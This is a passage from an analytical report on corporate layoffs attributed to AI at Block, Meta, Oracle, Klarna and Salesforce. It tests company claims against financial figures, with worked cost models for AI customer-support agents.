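Block's shares rose from $54.53 at the close just before the announcement to nearly $69 in trading that evening (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). American Banker reported a gain of 16% the next day. With roughly 600 million shares, that 16% gain added about $5 billion to the company's value, around six times the yearly saving that Block later projected. But Block had also reported strong results and raised its profit forecast that evening, so the cut doesn't explain the whole increase.

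### Does a 40% gain support a 40% cut?

If output stays fixed, a 40% gain in output per worker lets a company cut 29% of its staff. Cutting 40% requires each remaining worker to produce 67% more, because 1/0.6 is 1.67. Block's cut from 10,205 people to 6,000 requires a 70% gain.

Ahuja's 40% also applied only to engineers. Suppose engineers were half of the staff and Block cut 29% of them. The other departments would then have had to shrink by about 51% to bring the total cut to 40%, and each person left in them would have had to do roughly twice as much work.

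It is also unclear what the 40% measures. Estrada's wording suggests in one place that engineers used AI tools 40% more, and in another that their productivity rose by 40%. Even if the figure measures productivity, it has the same weakness as Uber's figure for code output.

Block also expected to grow, forecasting an 18% rise in gross profit for 2026. If the work had grown at the same rate, each remaining employee would have had to do nearly twice as much as before (1.18/0.6 = 1.97). That probably overstates the increase, since a payments company can process more payments without adding staff in proportion.

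Block had other ways to close the gap. Dorsey's letter promised "extreme focus" on four areas, which implies less work elsewhere, and Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term. Smaller teams also spend less time coordinating. *Coexisting with AI*, Chiang's second-hand account on a personal blog, describes squads of one to six people and 50% to 60% fewer layers of management. In one example, a 14-person team might become four people with a $2,000 token budget, each doing the work of 3.5 people. Dorsey was also counting on future gains, since he wrote that the tools were improving every week.

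The cost of AI alone can't explain the cut. For a company on a fixed budget to have to cut 40% of its staff, its AI cost ratio, *k*, would need to be 67%, or about $133,000 a year for each remaining worker with a loaded cost of $200,000. Block wasn't saving up for data centres either. It spent $155 million on property and equipment in all of 2025, and $790 million on share buybacks in the fourth quarter alone.

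### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja's main evidence was gross profit per employee. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. She said Block earned about $500,000 per employee in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if it met its targets.

Most of that last doubling in gross profit per employee comes from the cut itself. Block expected gross profit to grow from $10.36 billion to $12.20 billion, a factor of 1.18. Reducing the staff from 10,000 to 6,000 multiplies gross profit per employee by another 1.67, for a combined factor of 1.97.

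| Case | Gross profit | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.36bn | 10,000 | $1.04m |
| 2026 forecast, without the cut | $12.20bn | 10,000 | $1.22m |
| 2025 gross profit, with the cut | $10.36bn | 6,000 | $1.73m |
| 2026 forecast, with the cut | $12.20bn | 6,000 | $2.03m |

Any company can raise its gross profit per employee immediately by dismissing people, whether or not it uses AI. The ratio becomes informative later, once customers have had time to notice any effects of the cuts. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, notes that market conditions, new products and cost control also affect the ratio.

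Gross profit per employee has another weakness at a company that lends money. Block counts the income from its loans in gross profit but records the losses on them as operating expenses. When it lends more, the ratio rises straight away, even if many borrowers fail to repay.

Block reported that gross profit grew 22% in the third quarter of 2026, but growth was about 15% after subtracting losses on transactions, loans and consumer debts. Gross profit was about $578 million higher than a year earlier, while these losses rose by about $238 million, or 65.6%, to $601.7 million (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

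### How quickly the savings repay the severance

Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* puts the restructuring charges at $495 million through September, near the top of the $450 million to $500 million that Block had expected. That is about $124,000 for each of 4,000 jobs. How soon the savings cover it depends on the loaded cost of the people who left:

| Assumed loaded cost | Yearly saving on 4,000 jobs | Time to recover $495m |
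|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $600m | 9.9 months |
| $200,000 | $800m | 7.4 months |
| $250,000 | $1,000m | 5.9 months |

The middle row is probably closest. Baller Alert reports that Block expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, though an entertainment site is not the strongest source for company accounts. If most of the savings began in April, Block would have recovered its costs by about mid-November.

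If each of the remaining 6,000 people used $2,000 of AI tokens a month, which is heavy use, Block would pay $144 million a year. That would reduce an $800 million saving to $656 million and lengthen the payback period to nine months.

These figures also help explain why a company might prefer one large cut. Suppose Block had instead cut the same 4,000 jobs evenly over two years through attrition. It would have paid no severance, but an average of 2,000 of those jobs would still have been filled during that time, at a cost of $800 million. The immediate cut was cheaper, provided Block didn't need the work, but a gradual one would have let it stop cutting if the tools had performed worse than expected.

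### Results through September

Block's profits rose quickly after the cut. The table combines figures from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) with its third-quarter results. Adjusted operating income, the company's preferred measure of profit from its operations, leaves out restructuring costs and some legal charges.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income | New consumer loans |
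|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.66bn | 18% | $480m | $13.6bn |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87bn | 24% | $588m | $18.5bn |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91bn | 27% | $728m | $17.6bn |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17bn | 25% | $864m | $18.9bn |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24bn | 22% | $923m | $19bn |

Block's gross profit growth was speeding up before the cut. Gross profit has kept growing since, but a little more slowly, so the smaller staff did not obviously make Block grow faster.

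Much of that growth came from lending. Borrow, Cash App's short-term loan, had more than tripled its volume in the year before the cut. In the second quarter of 2026, the part of the business that includes Borrow supplied $387 million of the $629 million rise in gross profit.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 92% rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending, which understates the effect of the staff cut. A yearly saving of $800 million to $900 million comes to $200 million to $225 million a quarter, close to half of the $443 million increase. Without that saving, and with the same gross profit, adjusted operating income would have been around $700 million to $720 million, still a rise of about 50%.

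Part of the saving appears in product development, the budget that pays most of the engineers. This spending fell 16% in the second quarter, which Block attributed to lower staff costs after February. In the third quarter it was $636 million, down 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is a saving of about $80 million. Block spent more in other areas, including sales and marketing, where costs rose 21% in the second quarter.

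The adjusted figures make the whole year look better than it was because they exclude large charges. Under standard accounting rules, Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, after $743 million of restructuring, legal and similar charges. It recorded another $435 million of such charges in the third quarter, most of them for legal matters.

In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block ship products sooner despite the cut (Adams 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In its second-quarter letter, Block said that agents helped write and review nearly all changes to its live software in June. Neither statement includes a measure of how much more useful work the company completes.

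The second-quarter letter and the coverage of the third-quarter results mention no outages or rehiring caused by the cut. A company has little reason to publicise such problems, and some may take longer than two quarters to appear. New hires would not necessarily mean Block had cut too far, because Ahuja said in March that the company would keep recruiting in sales and AI engineering.

However, Block cut jobs again. On November 4, the day after it published its third-quarter results, it told staff in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations that it was cutting some of their roles. Baller Alert, citing messages seen by Business Insider, reported that Block did not disclose the number. The notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. Employees in the United States could get at least seven weeks of severance plus a week for each year of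 service, and those who signed an agreement could also get up to 90 days' pay without working. Health cover lasted three months instead of six.

The new round weakens Dorsey's case for a single cut, since staff had reason to think February's cut was the last. Investors seemed unconcerned. The shares rose 15.3% that day to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), about 60% above their price before the February announcement.

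### Was Block overstaffed?

Many critics thought that Block was correcting its earlier hiring and that AI was partly a cover for other reasons. Block had about 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown far faster than its business. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

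Dorsey accepted some of this. He said Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because Square and Cash App had separate organisations, but that it had fixed this structure in 2024. He thought that blaming overhiring alone ignored the company's expansion into lending, banking and instalment payments.

Ahuja rejected the explanation more firmly. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Estrada, and pointed to the rise in gross profit per employee. But that ratio rises whether a company removes people it never needed or AI makes people more productive, so the increase doesn't show which explanation is right.

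The timing also weakens her argument. By March 2026, Block had been using Goose internally for about 18 months, so since around September 2024. Gross profit per employee was $750,000 for 2024 as a whole, up from about $500,000 at the peak of hiring, and Goose can have contributed little to that increase. In 2025 the ratio rose by a third while gross profit rose 17%, so headcount fell by about 12%. A good part of the improvement therefore came from earlier job cuts and unfilled posts.

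Overhiring does not fully explain the cut either. Block's headcount had already fallen by about 2,800 from its peak before February, and the company earned twice as much gross profit per employee as in 2019. If AI had added nothing, two-fifths of the remaining staff would have had to be unnecessary. Gross profit also grew more than 20% in each of the next two quarters, which probably would not have happened without some gain from AI.

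A combination of AI and other causes fits the figures better. If AI raised output by 40% in every department, which is a generous assumption, the 6,000 people who stayed could do the work of 8,400. Block had 10,205, so about 1,800 jobs, or 18% of the total, must have been cut for other reasons, such as overstaffing, cancelled projects or heavier workloads. If the average gain was only 20%, that number rises to about 3,000, most of the cut.

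Next year should provide a better test. Block forecasts 15% growth in gross profit in 2027, to $14.52 billion. If it reaches that with about 6,000 people and without a matching rise in loan losses, the February cut will no longer explain the increase in gross profit per employee.

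## Meta and Oracle: cutting staff to help pay for AI investment

Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and Oracle (a software and cloud company) both cut thousands of jobs while spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. Their payroll savings cover only a few per cent of that spending. Block, by contrast, expects to save about five times as much on payroll each year as it spent on property and equipment in 2025.

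### Meta's cut in May

On April 23, 2026, Meta told its staff that it would lay off about 10% of them, roughly 8,000 people, on May 20. It would also leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, wrote in a memo that the cuts would make Meta more efficient and help it "offset the other investments we're making". Bloomberg published the memo and Meta confirmed it, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

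Gale did not specify in that sentence which investments she meant. Finance chief Susan Li was clearer six days later, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Speaking about the growth in infrastructure spending, she said "a leaner operating model" would let Meta move faster and help offset its substantial investments. She had just disclosed that new cloud and equipment deals had added $107 billion to Meta's contractual commitments in one quarter.

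On the same call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that one or two people were increasingly building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, and that he wanted teams no bigger than they needed to be. He gave no productivity figure for the company as a whole, and he rejected the idea that AI would replace people.

Meta's sales grew quickly, but its capital expenditure grew faster, as its results and Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) show. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, and free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure.

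| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Capital expenditure | Operating margin | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $51.2bn | 26% | $19.4bn | 40% | $10.6bn |
| Q1 2026 | $56.3bn | 33% | $19.8bn | 41% | $12.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | $60.8bn | 28% | $31.1bn | 31% | $0.8bn |
| Q3 2026 | $64.6bn | 26% | $34.9bn | 20% | −$2.1bn |

Legal charges and severance account for part of the fall in Meta's margin. Second-quarter costs included both. Third-quarter costs included a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without these costs, the margin was about 37% in the second quarter and 35% in the third, five to six percentage points lower than a year earlier.

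In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, including roughly 8,000 it was laying off. Without them, Meta had about 67,500, or 14% fewer than at the end of 2025. Earlier layoffs and attrition must account for the rest of the decline.

Meta's spending on staff nevertheless went up. On the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that, severance aside, pay had risen because Meta hired technical staff over the past year, particularly AI specialists. She also listed tokens from other companies' AI models among the main causes of higher costs. Share-based pay alone rose by $4.7 billion in the first half of the year, which is probably more than the May cut will save in twelve months. Some of the payroll Meta saved has therefore gone to more expensive employees.

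### Oracle's 21,000 fewer employees

Oracle had about 141,000 employees on May 31, 2026, the end of its financial year, down 13% from 162,000 a year earlier. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, up from $374 million. In the same year, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026).

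The fall of 21,000 is a net figure that reflects resignations and hiring as well as layoffs, so the number of layoffs could be higher or lower. Engadget's headline, *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026), gives the 21,000 as the number of layoffs.

Oracle's annual filing names the use of AI in its own operations as one of several reasons for the job cuts, although The Next Web's headline says the filing explicitly blames AI. Verdict (2026) lists the other reasons as acquisitions, performance issues, and changes in management, products and strategy. The evidence that Oracle cut jobs to fund data centres is second-hand. To Vima (2026) reports that Oracle presented the cuts internally as a way to move money from older divisions into cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Meta's finance chief, by contrast, publicly linked the company's job cuts to its AI investment.

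Oracle's staff cuts may also reflect a change in what it sells. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows that cloud services rose from 43% to 51% of revenue in a year. Within cloud services, rented computing infrastructure overtook business applications, rising from 18% to about 27% of Oracle's total revenue. A data centre probably needs fewer employees per dollar of revenue than a software or consulting business, so this shift would reduce the staff Oracle needs even if AI did none of their work.

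### Cutting staff without a productivity gain

A 25% productivity gain lets a team of ten engineers shrink to eight without losing output. If a company instead cuts two $200,000 engineers to free $400,000 for chips, and AI has not made the other eight more productive, it loses the two engineers' work. The cut can still make sense if the chips bring in more money than the two engineers did. That may be the case at Meta, since it uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and its advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter.

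A company that cuts staff to fund investment only has to believe that the money will earn more elsewhere. It may drop the work that the departing staff did, whereas a company that cuts staff because of productivity has to show that the remaining workers finish the same work.

Meta's cut shows signs of both cost-saving and automation. International Business Times UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* (2026) reports that engineering and product teams were hit hardest. Coding agents are most useful to engineers, but engineers are also expensive, so either motive would lead Meta to cut them. In OPB's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026), a source told NPR about a move of 7,000 other employees to teams working on AI, which looks more like a change of priorities than automation.

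### How much of the AI bill do the savings cover?

Neither company has published the full cost of employing the people who left. The usual estimate of $200,000 a year per person is almost certainly too low for Meta, whose share-based pay alone averaged about $177,000 per employee in the first half of 2026. A few very large packages for AI researchers inflate that average, so $400,000 a year is a reasonable guess for the people Meta laid off. For Oracle, $150,000 may be closer, because about two-thirds of its staff work outside the United States, where pay is often lower.

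The table uses $140 billion for Meta's capital expenditure in 2026, the midpoint of its latest forecast, and $55.7 billion for Oracle's in its last financial year.

| Company and jobs | Assumed loaded cost | Yearly saving | Share of yearly capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 8,000 | $200,000 | $1.6bn | 1.1% |
| Meta, 8,000 | $400,000 | $3.2bn | 2.3% |
| Meta, 8,000 | $600,000 | $4.8bn | 3.4% |
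| Oracle, 21,000 | $100,000 | $2.1bn | 3.8% |
| Oracle, 21,000 | $150,000 | $3.2bn | 5.7% |
| Oracle, 21,000 | $200,000 | $4.2bn | 7.5% |

On the middle estimates, a year of savings pays for about eight days of Meta's capital expenditure and three weeks of Oracle's. The Next Web (2026) also counts Meta's 6,000 unfilled jobs, for a total of 14,000. That would raise Meta's saving to $5.6 billion, or 4% of its annual capital expenditure, but leaving a job empty avoids a future cost without reducing the current payroll.

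Job cuts alone could not pay for investment on this scale. If Meta saved $400,000 a year for each person it dismissed, it would have to dismiss 350,000 people to save $140 billion a year, more than four times as many as it employed.

Small changes in equipment prices can also cancel out the savings. Six days after announcing the layoffs, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by almost $10 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Zuckerberg said most of the increase came from more expensive components, particularly memory chips. The increase equals about three years of savings from cutting the 8,000 jobs.

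Meta got far more cash from pausing share buybacks and borrowing than from layoffs. It spent nothing on buybacks in the first half of 2026, compared with $22.9 billion a year earlier, which freed about seven times as much cash in six months as the layoffs save in a year. It also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter.

### What the savings can do

Saving $3.2 billion is small next to Meta's capital expenditure but noticeable in its profit. Meta's 2026 revenue should be about $256 billion if the fourth quarter matches its forecast, so the saving would add about 1.2 percentage points to full-year operating margin. That would offset roughly a quarter of the margin's recent decline, excluding legal charges and severance.

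The benefit in 2026 is much smaller. If the savings began in July, Meta would save $1.6 billion by December, or about $400 million after subtracting $1.18 billion in severance. Most of the gain will come in 2027.

The layoffs add less to free cash flow than to profit. Meta pays much of its compensation in shares, which count as an expense but use no cash when Meta grants them. If half of the $400,000 was in shares, the layoffs save about $400 million of cash a quarter. Meta's quarterly free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

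Oracle, which spends more cash than it brings in, could use its payroll savings to pay much of the interest on money borrowed to build data centres. The savings are too small to buy the centres themselves. At an interest rate of 6%, borrowing $55.7 billion would cost $3.3 billion a year, close to the middle estimate of the payroll savings. Oracle would still have to repay the principal.

A company may also cut jobs to show investors that it is controlling other costs. This had limited success at Meta. After the second-quarter results, analysts raised their forecasts for its spending and lowered those for its profit, and the shares fell, according to S&P Global (2026). The shares rose more than 5% in late trading after the next results, and Gerut reported that investors were focusing on revenue growth and Meta's new AI tools.

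### Depreciation and later pressure on payroll

Salaries and data centres reduce profit at different speeds. A company records a salary as a cost in the month the employee earns it. When it buys servers, it pays at once but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. This yearly charge is called depreciation. For example, $100 million of servers expected to last five years add $20 million a year to costs. The charge starts only when the equipment enters service, so a half-built data centre adds no depreciation yet.

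Meta's depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) came to $6.4 billion in the second quarter, $2.0 billion more than a year earlier. Over a full year, that increase would be $8 billion, two and a half times the estimated saving from the layoffs. The charge will keep rising because capital expenditure grew faster, by 83% compared with 46%.

If the assets Meta buys for $140 billion in 2026 last seven years on average, with servers wearing out sooner and buildings later, their depreciation will add $20 billion a year to its costs into the early 2030s. If Meta kept spending $140 billion a year, each year's purchases would add another $20 billion, and depreciation on these purchases would reach $140 billion a year after seven years.

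Pressure on payroll can outlast the construction boom because a company that stops buying chips improves its cash flow immediately but still has to record depreciation on the chips it owns. If revenue disappoints, it has to find savings among the costs it can still change, and payroll is one of the largest. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* (2026) predicts that Meta will keep trimming its organisation as AI costs rise.

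If Meta's revenue keeps growing as it has, the company can absorb its higher depreciation without more layoffs. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, several times the recent increase in depreciation. The risk of layoffs is greatest at a company that builds data centres for demand that arrives late or not at all.

### Do other companies accept the link?

Amazon and Microsoft deny that they cut jobs to pay for AI. In LeadDev's *Are Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta bankrolling AI with layoffs?* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said its cuts were meant to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy. Microsoft said it was investing in people and technology together. Alan Cohen, an analyst at the currency comparison site RationalFX, argued that layoffs were indirectly funding AI and that this was hard to disprove, given how much the companies were spending.

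Cohen's argument is plausible but hard to test. Companies pool their cash, so nobody can trace savings on salaries to spending on chips, and large companies also cut jobs when they are not building data centres. At Amazon, as at Meta, the savings from job cuts are small compared with capital spending. LeadDev reports that Amazon had cut 16,600 jobs by June and planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure. At $200,000 per job, the savings would cover 1.7% of that. Executives' own explanations are therefore better evidence of motive than the size of the spending.

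### Plans since the cuts

In April, The Next Web reported that Meta planned further layoffs in the second half of 2026 but had not settled their timing or size. Neither Gerut nor Xinhua mentions a second round in their October reports on Meta's results. Meta raised the low end of its capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and said it would move investment from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI. It also said it would create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to fund investment and pay employees.

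Oracle warned in its annual filing that its use of AI might lead to further job cuts. Republic World's *Oracle Workforce Shrinks by 21,000 Employees Following Restructuring & AI Adoption Efforts* (2026) puts Oracle's projected capital expenditure at $70 billion, about $14 billion more than in the past year. At $150,000 a year per employee, that increase equals the yearly cost of 95,000 people, or two-thirds of Oracle's remaining staff.

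## Klarna and Salesforce: AI agents in customer support

Meta and Oracle could cut staff without showing that AI had taken over the employees' work. Outsiders can more easily check whether AI has done so in customer support. Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for instalment plans, and Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, both use AI agents to answer customers. Klarna's workforce and Salesforce's support team have both shrunk by more than 40%. The agents do a good deal of work at both companies, but probably not enough to explain cuts of that size.

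### The cost of a support case

Support work arrives as separate cases, such as a late refund or a forgotten password. A company can count the cases, work out what each one costs and record whether the customer got an answer. Few other office jobs have such a clear unit of output, so the costs of AI and people are easiest to compare in support.

Suppose an AI agent tries every case first, at a cost of *a* per case. It resolves a share *r* of them and passes the rest to a person, who costs *h* per case. The average cost of a case is then:

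*a* + (1 − *r*)*h*

Without AI, the average cost per case is *h*, so AI saves money when *a* is less than *rh*. This is the general break-even rule applied to a case instead of a worker.

Suppose a support worker has a loaded cost of $60,000 a year and handles 10,000 cases, or about 40 a working day. Each case then costs $6 (*h*). If AI attempts every case at $1 each (*a*) and resolves 60% of them (*r*), the average cost per case falls to $3.40, and people handle 60% fewer cases.

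The company can't cut 60% of its support staff, though, because AI tends to resolve the easy cases. If the remaining cases take 1.5 times as long as the old average, each costs $9, and the average across all cases rises to $4.60. The company then needs 40% fewer support staff, since 0.4 × 1.5 is 0.6. This can happen even if customers' problems are no harder than before, because the 60% of cases the agent resolved were short and made up only 40% of the work.

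The company counts some cases as resolved when they are not. A customer who gives up and closes the chat can look the same in the records as one who got an answer. If 10 in every 100 customers come back after the AI agent has marked their case as resolved, and a person then handles it for $6, the average cost rises to $5.20. If 23 in every 100 come back, AI saves almost nothing, although the company's records still show a resolution rate of 60%.

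| Assumption | Average cost of a case | Fall in staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $6.00 | none |
| AI resolves 60% | $3.40 | 60% |
| Remaining cases also take 1.5 times as long | $4.60 | 40% |
| 10 in 100 customers also come back | $5.20 | 30% |
| 23 in 100 come back instead of 10 | $5.98 | 17% |

A manager with 100 support workers who plans from the 60% figure would keep 40, but if 10 in 100 customers come back, the team needs 70. Each of those 40 would then have to do 75% more work. The formula also leaves out any business the company loses when customers give up for good, because those customers add nothing to the support department's costs.

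### Klarna's assistant and its headcount

Klarna launched an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024. A month later, it said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. By November 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski had raised that figure to 853 and put the savings at about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). If that is a yearly saving, it comes to about $70,000 for each full-time worker.

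The figure of 853 is Klarna's estimate of how many people it would need to do the assistant's work, not a count of people who left. Klarna buys much of its customer service from outside companies, whose staff do not appear in its headcount. When the assistant takes over a contractor's work, Klarna saves money but employs as many people as before.

Klarna's own headcount nevertheless fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in late 2025 (Resultsense, 2025). Even if all 853 had been employees, they would explain only about a third of the fall, which also began before the assistant existed.

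Klarna shrank through attrition and a hiring freeze, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. To shrink this much in three years, a company must lose about 19% of its staff each year without replacing them. Klarna avoided mass layoffs over this period, but it had little control over who left.

Klarna's payroll fell far less than its headcount because average pay rose from $126,000 to $203,000. Total pay fell 15%, from about $696 million to $590 million. Klarna gave raises, and the average may also have risen because lower-paid people left.

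In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) reported that headcount was down 49% since 2022 and that revenue per employee had risen 3.6 times, to $1.24 million. Halving the staff roughly doubles this ratio, and revenue growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The ratio has the same weakness as Block's gross profit per employee, and it also ignores contractors. Operating expenses are less misleading here because they include payments to contractors. They fell 8% while quarterly revenue rose 104%, so Klarna did become much more efficient, but revenue growth contributed far more than savings.

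### Klarna hires people for service again

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and the quality of its service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, so that anyone who wanted to could speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an industry analyst, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI, as GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports.

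Klarna kept the assistant, and six months after Siemiatkowski's admission it raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time staff. The new hires probably handle cases that the assistant resolves badly or that customers don't want to discuss with it. In terms of the formula, Klarna had overestimated *r* or overlooked the customers it was annoying.

Klarna's revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating result was positive and its net loss was smaller than a year earlier, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Revenue reached $1.01 billion, but profit fell short of expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). Growth was much slower than the 38% Klarna reported for the last quarter of 2025. If growth stays at 12%, revenue per employee will rise much more slowly unless Klarna keeps reducing its headcount.

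### Salesforce's 4,000 fewer support jobs

In early 2025, Salesforce began using its own product, Agentforce, to answer questions on its help site. That summer, chief executive Marc Benioff said in a podcast interview that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. The staff probably had the harder cases, so the similar scores don't establish that the agent was as good as they were.

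Martin reports in *Half of Salesforce’s 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be “Redeployed”* that Benioff had earlier thought that about half of the 9,000 could move into roles such as sales development. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reports that, after the podcast, Salesforce said it had moved "hundreds" into professional services, sales and customer success, and no longer needed to replace every support engineer who left. A Salesforce article from 2026 also gives the number as hundreds.

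If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 people left the support team in some other way. Attrition could explain this only if a third of the team left in about eight months, assuming the cut began when Salesforce deployed the agent. Klarna's attrition rate was 19% a year. Salesforce may have started shrinking the team earlier, or Benioff's figures may cover more than one kind of change.

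### Did the agents replace 4,000 people?

Salesforce's support caseload fell by much less than its stated support staff numbers. *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports that Agentforce handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year, while support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000. If 5,000 people now handle 92% of the cases that 9,000 used to handle, each handles about 66% more. The remaining cases are probably harder too.

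AI tools may have made the staff faster, and Salesforce may have moved some of their work to other teams. Its customer base also grew, so without the agent its caseload would have risen instead of falling. If the increase would have been 10%, for example, the agent prevented about 18 cases for every 100 in the previous year, which is still well short of a 44% reduction.

The savings also look small for 4,000 jobs. Ferrazzi and Smith put them at $100 million a year, or $25,000 per job. If a support worker costs $100,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, that would pay for 1,000 workers. The two figures could still be compatible, because Salesforce employs some support staff in countries with lower pay and the $100 million may be net of the cost of running the agent. But Benioff's number on its own is weak evidence that AI replaced 4,000 people.

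A high resolution rate can have a small effect on staffing, partly because not every conversation with an AI agent replaces a case that staff would have handled. Salesforce reported a resolution rate of 63% after 2.6 million conversations. At that rate, 3 million conversations would include about 1.9 million resolutions, 11 times the drop in the number of cases. Without the agent, many of these customers would probably have searched the help pages or asked no one. For staff planning, *r* should be the share of cases that people would otherwise have handled, which a company cannot get from its chat records.

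The rate also varies by period and perhaps by counting method. Martin mentions an earlier figure of 85%. When Salesforce launched a new product in June 2026, it reported that Agentforce had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries.

### Paying for each resolved case

That product, Help Agent, is a ready-made support agent. Dotson (2026) reports in *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* that Salesforce's customers pay only when it resolves an issue from start to finish. Salesforce says it doesn't charge them if someone gives negative feedback or asks for a person.

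In August, Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* listed three ways to pay for agents that serve customers: $2 per conversation, $2 per Help Agent resolution, or $500 for 100,000 credits. By October, Salesforce offered the per-conversation price only to customers who already had it. A simple action uses 20 credits, which cost 10 cents. An agent that checks a customer's identity and looks up an order takes two actions for 20 cents, while a phone call to change a reservation costs 60 cents.

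The table applies these prices to the example above, with a human cost of $6 per case and without the adjustments for harder cases and returning customers:

| Way of paying | Average cost if AI resolves 60% | Average cost if AI resolves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $4.40 | $6.20 |
| $2 per resolution | $3.60 | $4.80 |
| Credits, at 20 cents per case | $2.60 | $4.40 |

A company that pays per conversation loses money if the agent resolves fewer than a third of cases. If it pays per resolution, the average cost is 2*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*, and the vendor covers the cost of failed attempts. AI then saves money at any resolution rate, as long as the cases it resolves would have cost more than $2 each. Credits are cheapest in this example, but the company pays for every action whether or not it helps, and a complicated case can take many actions.

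When a company pays per resolution, its bill depends on how the contract defines one. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* asks who audits the results and predicts haggling over definitions. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to settle, before they sign, who decides what counts. A contract might count a case as resolved when the customer leaves without getting an answer but doesn't complain. If that customer calls the next day, the company pays $2 to Salesforce and $6 for a person to handle the case, or $8 instead of the $6 it would have paid if a person had taken the case at the start.

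Salesforce has an incentive to count generously, since it earns $2 each time. A buyer can protect itself by checking how many customers contact support again within, say, a week, and should do so before cutting any jobs.

### Salesforce's doubts about language models

Around the start of 2026, Salesforce executives became more cautious in public about large language models, the kind of AI these agents use to read and write text. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* attributes the change to the models' randomness, their tendency to ignore instructions, and "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task when a user asks about something else. The Information first reported the change.

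Salesforce disputed that it was losing trust in language models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan that a language model alone was not enough and that 90% consistency was unacceptable in finance or healthcare. He said models become less consistent as a process grows more complex.

An AI agent is more likely to make a mistake when a case has more steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a five-step refund correctly 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Salesforce therefore lets the model interpret the customer's request and reply, while software with fixed rules carries out the steps that must be exact. This should raise the share of cases that AI can safely resolve, but someone has to write and maintain the rules.

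Salesforce is still investing in AI support, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, which sells a customer service agent built on its own model (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce has also changed how it talks about staff. Benioff had said he needed fewer people, but a later company article describes the staffing changes under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing".

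### Commonwealth Bank and other reversals

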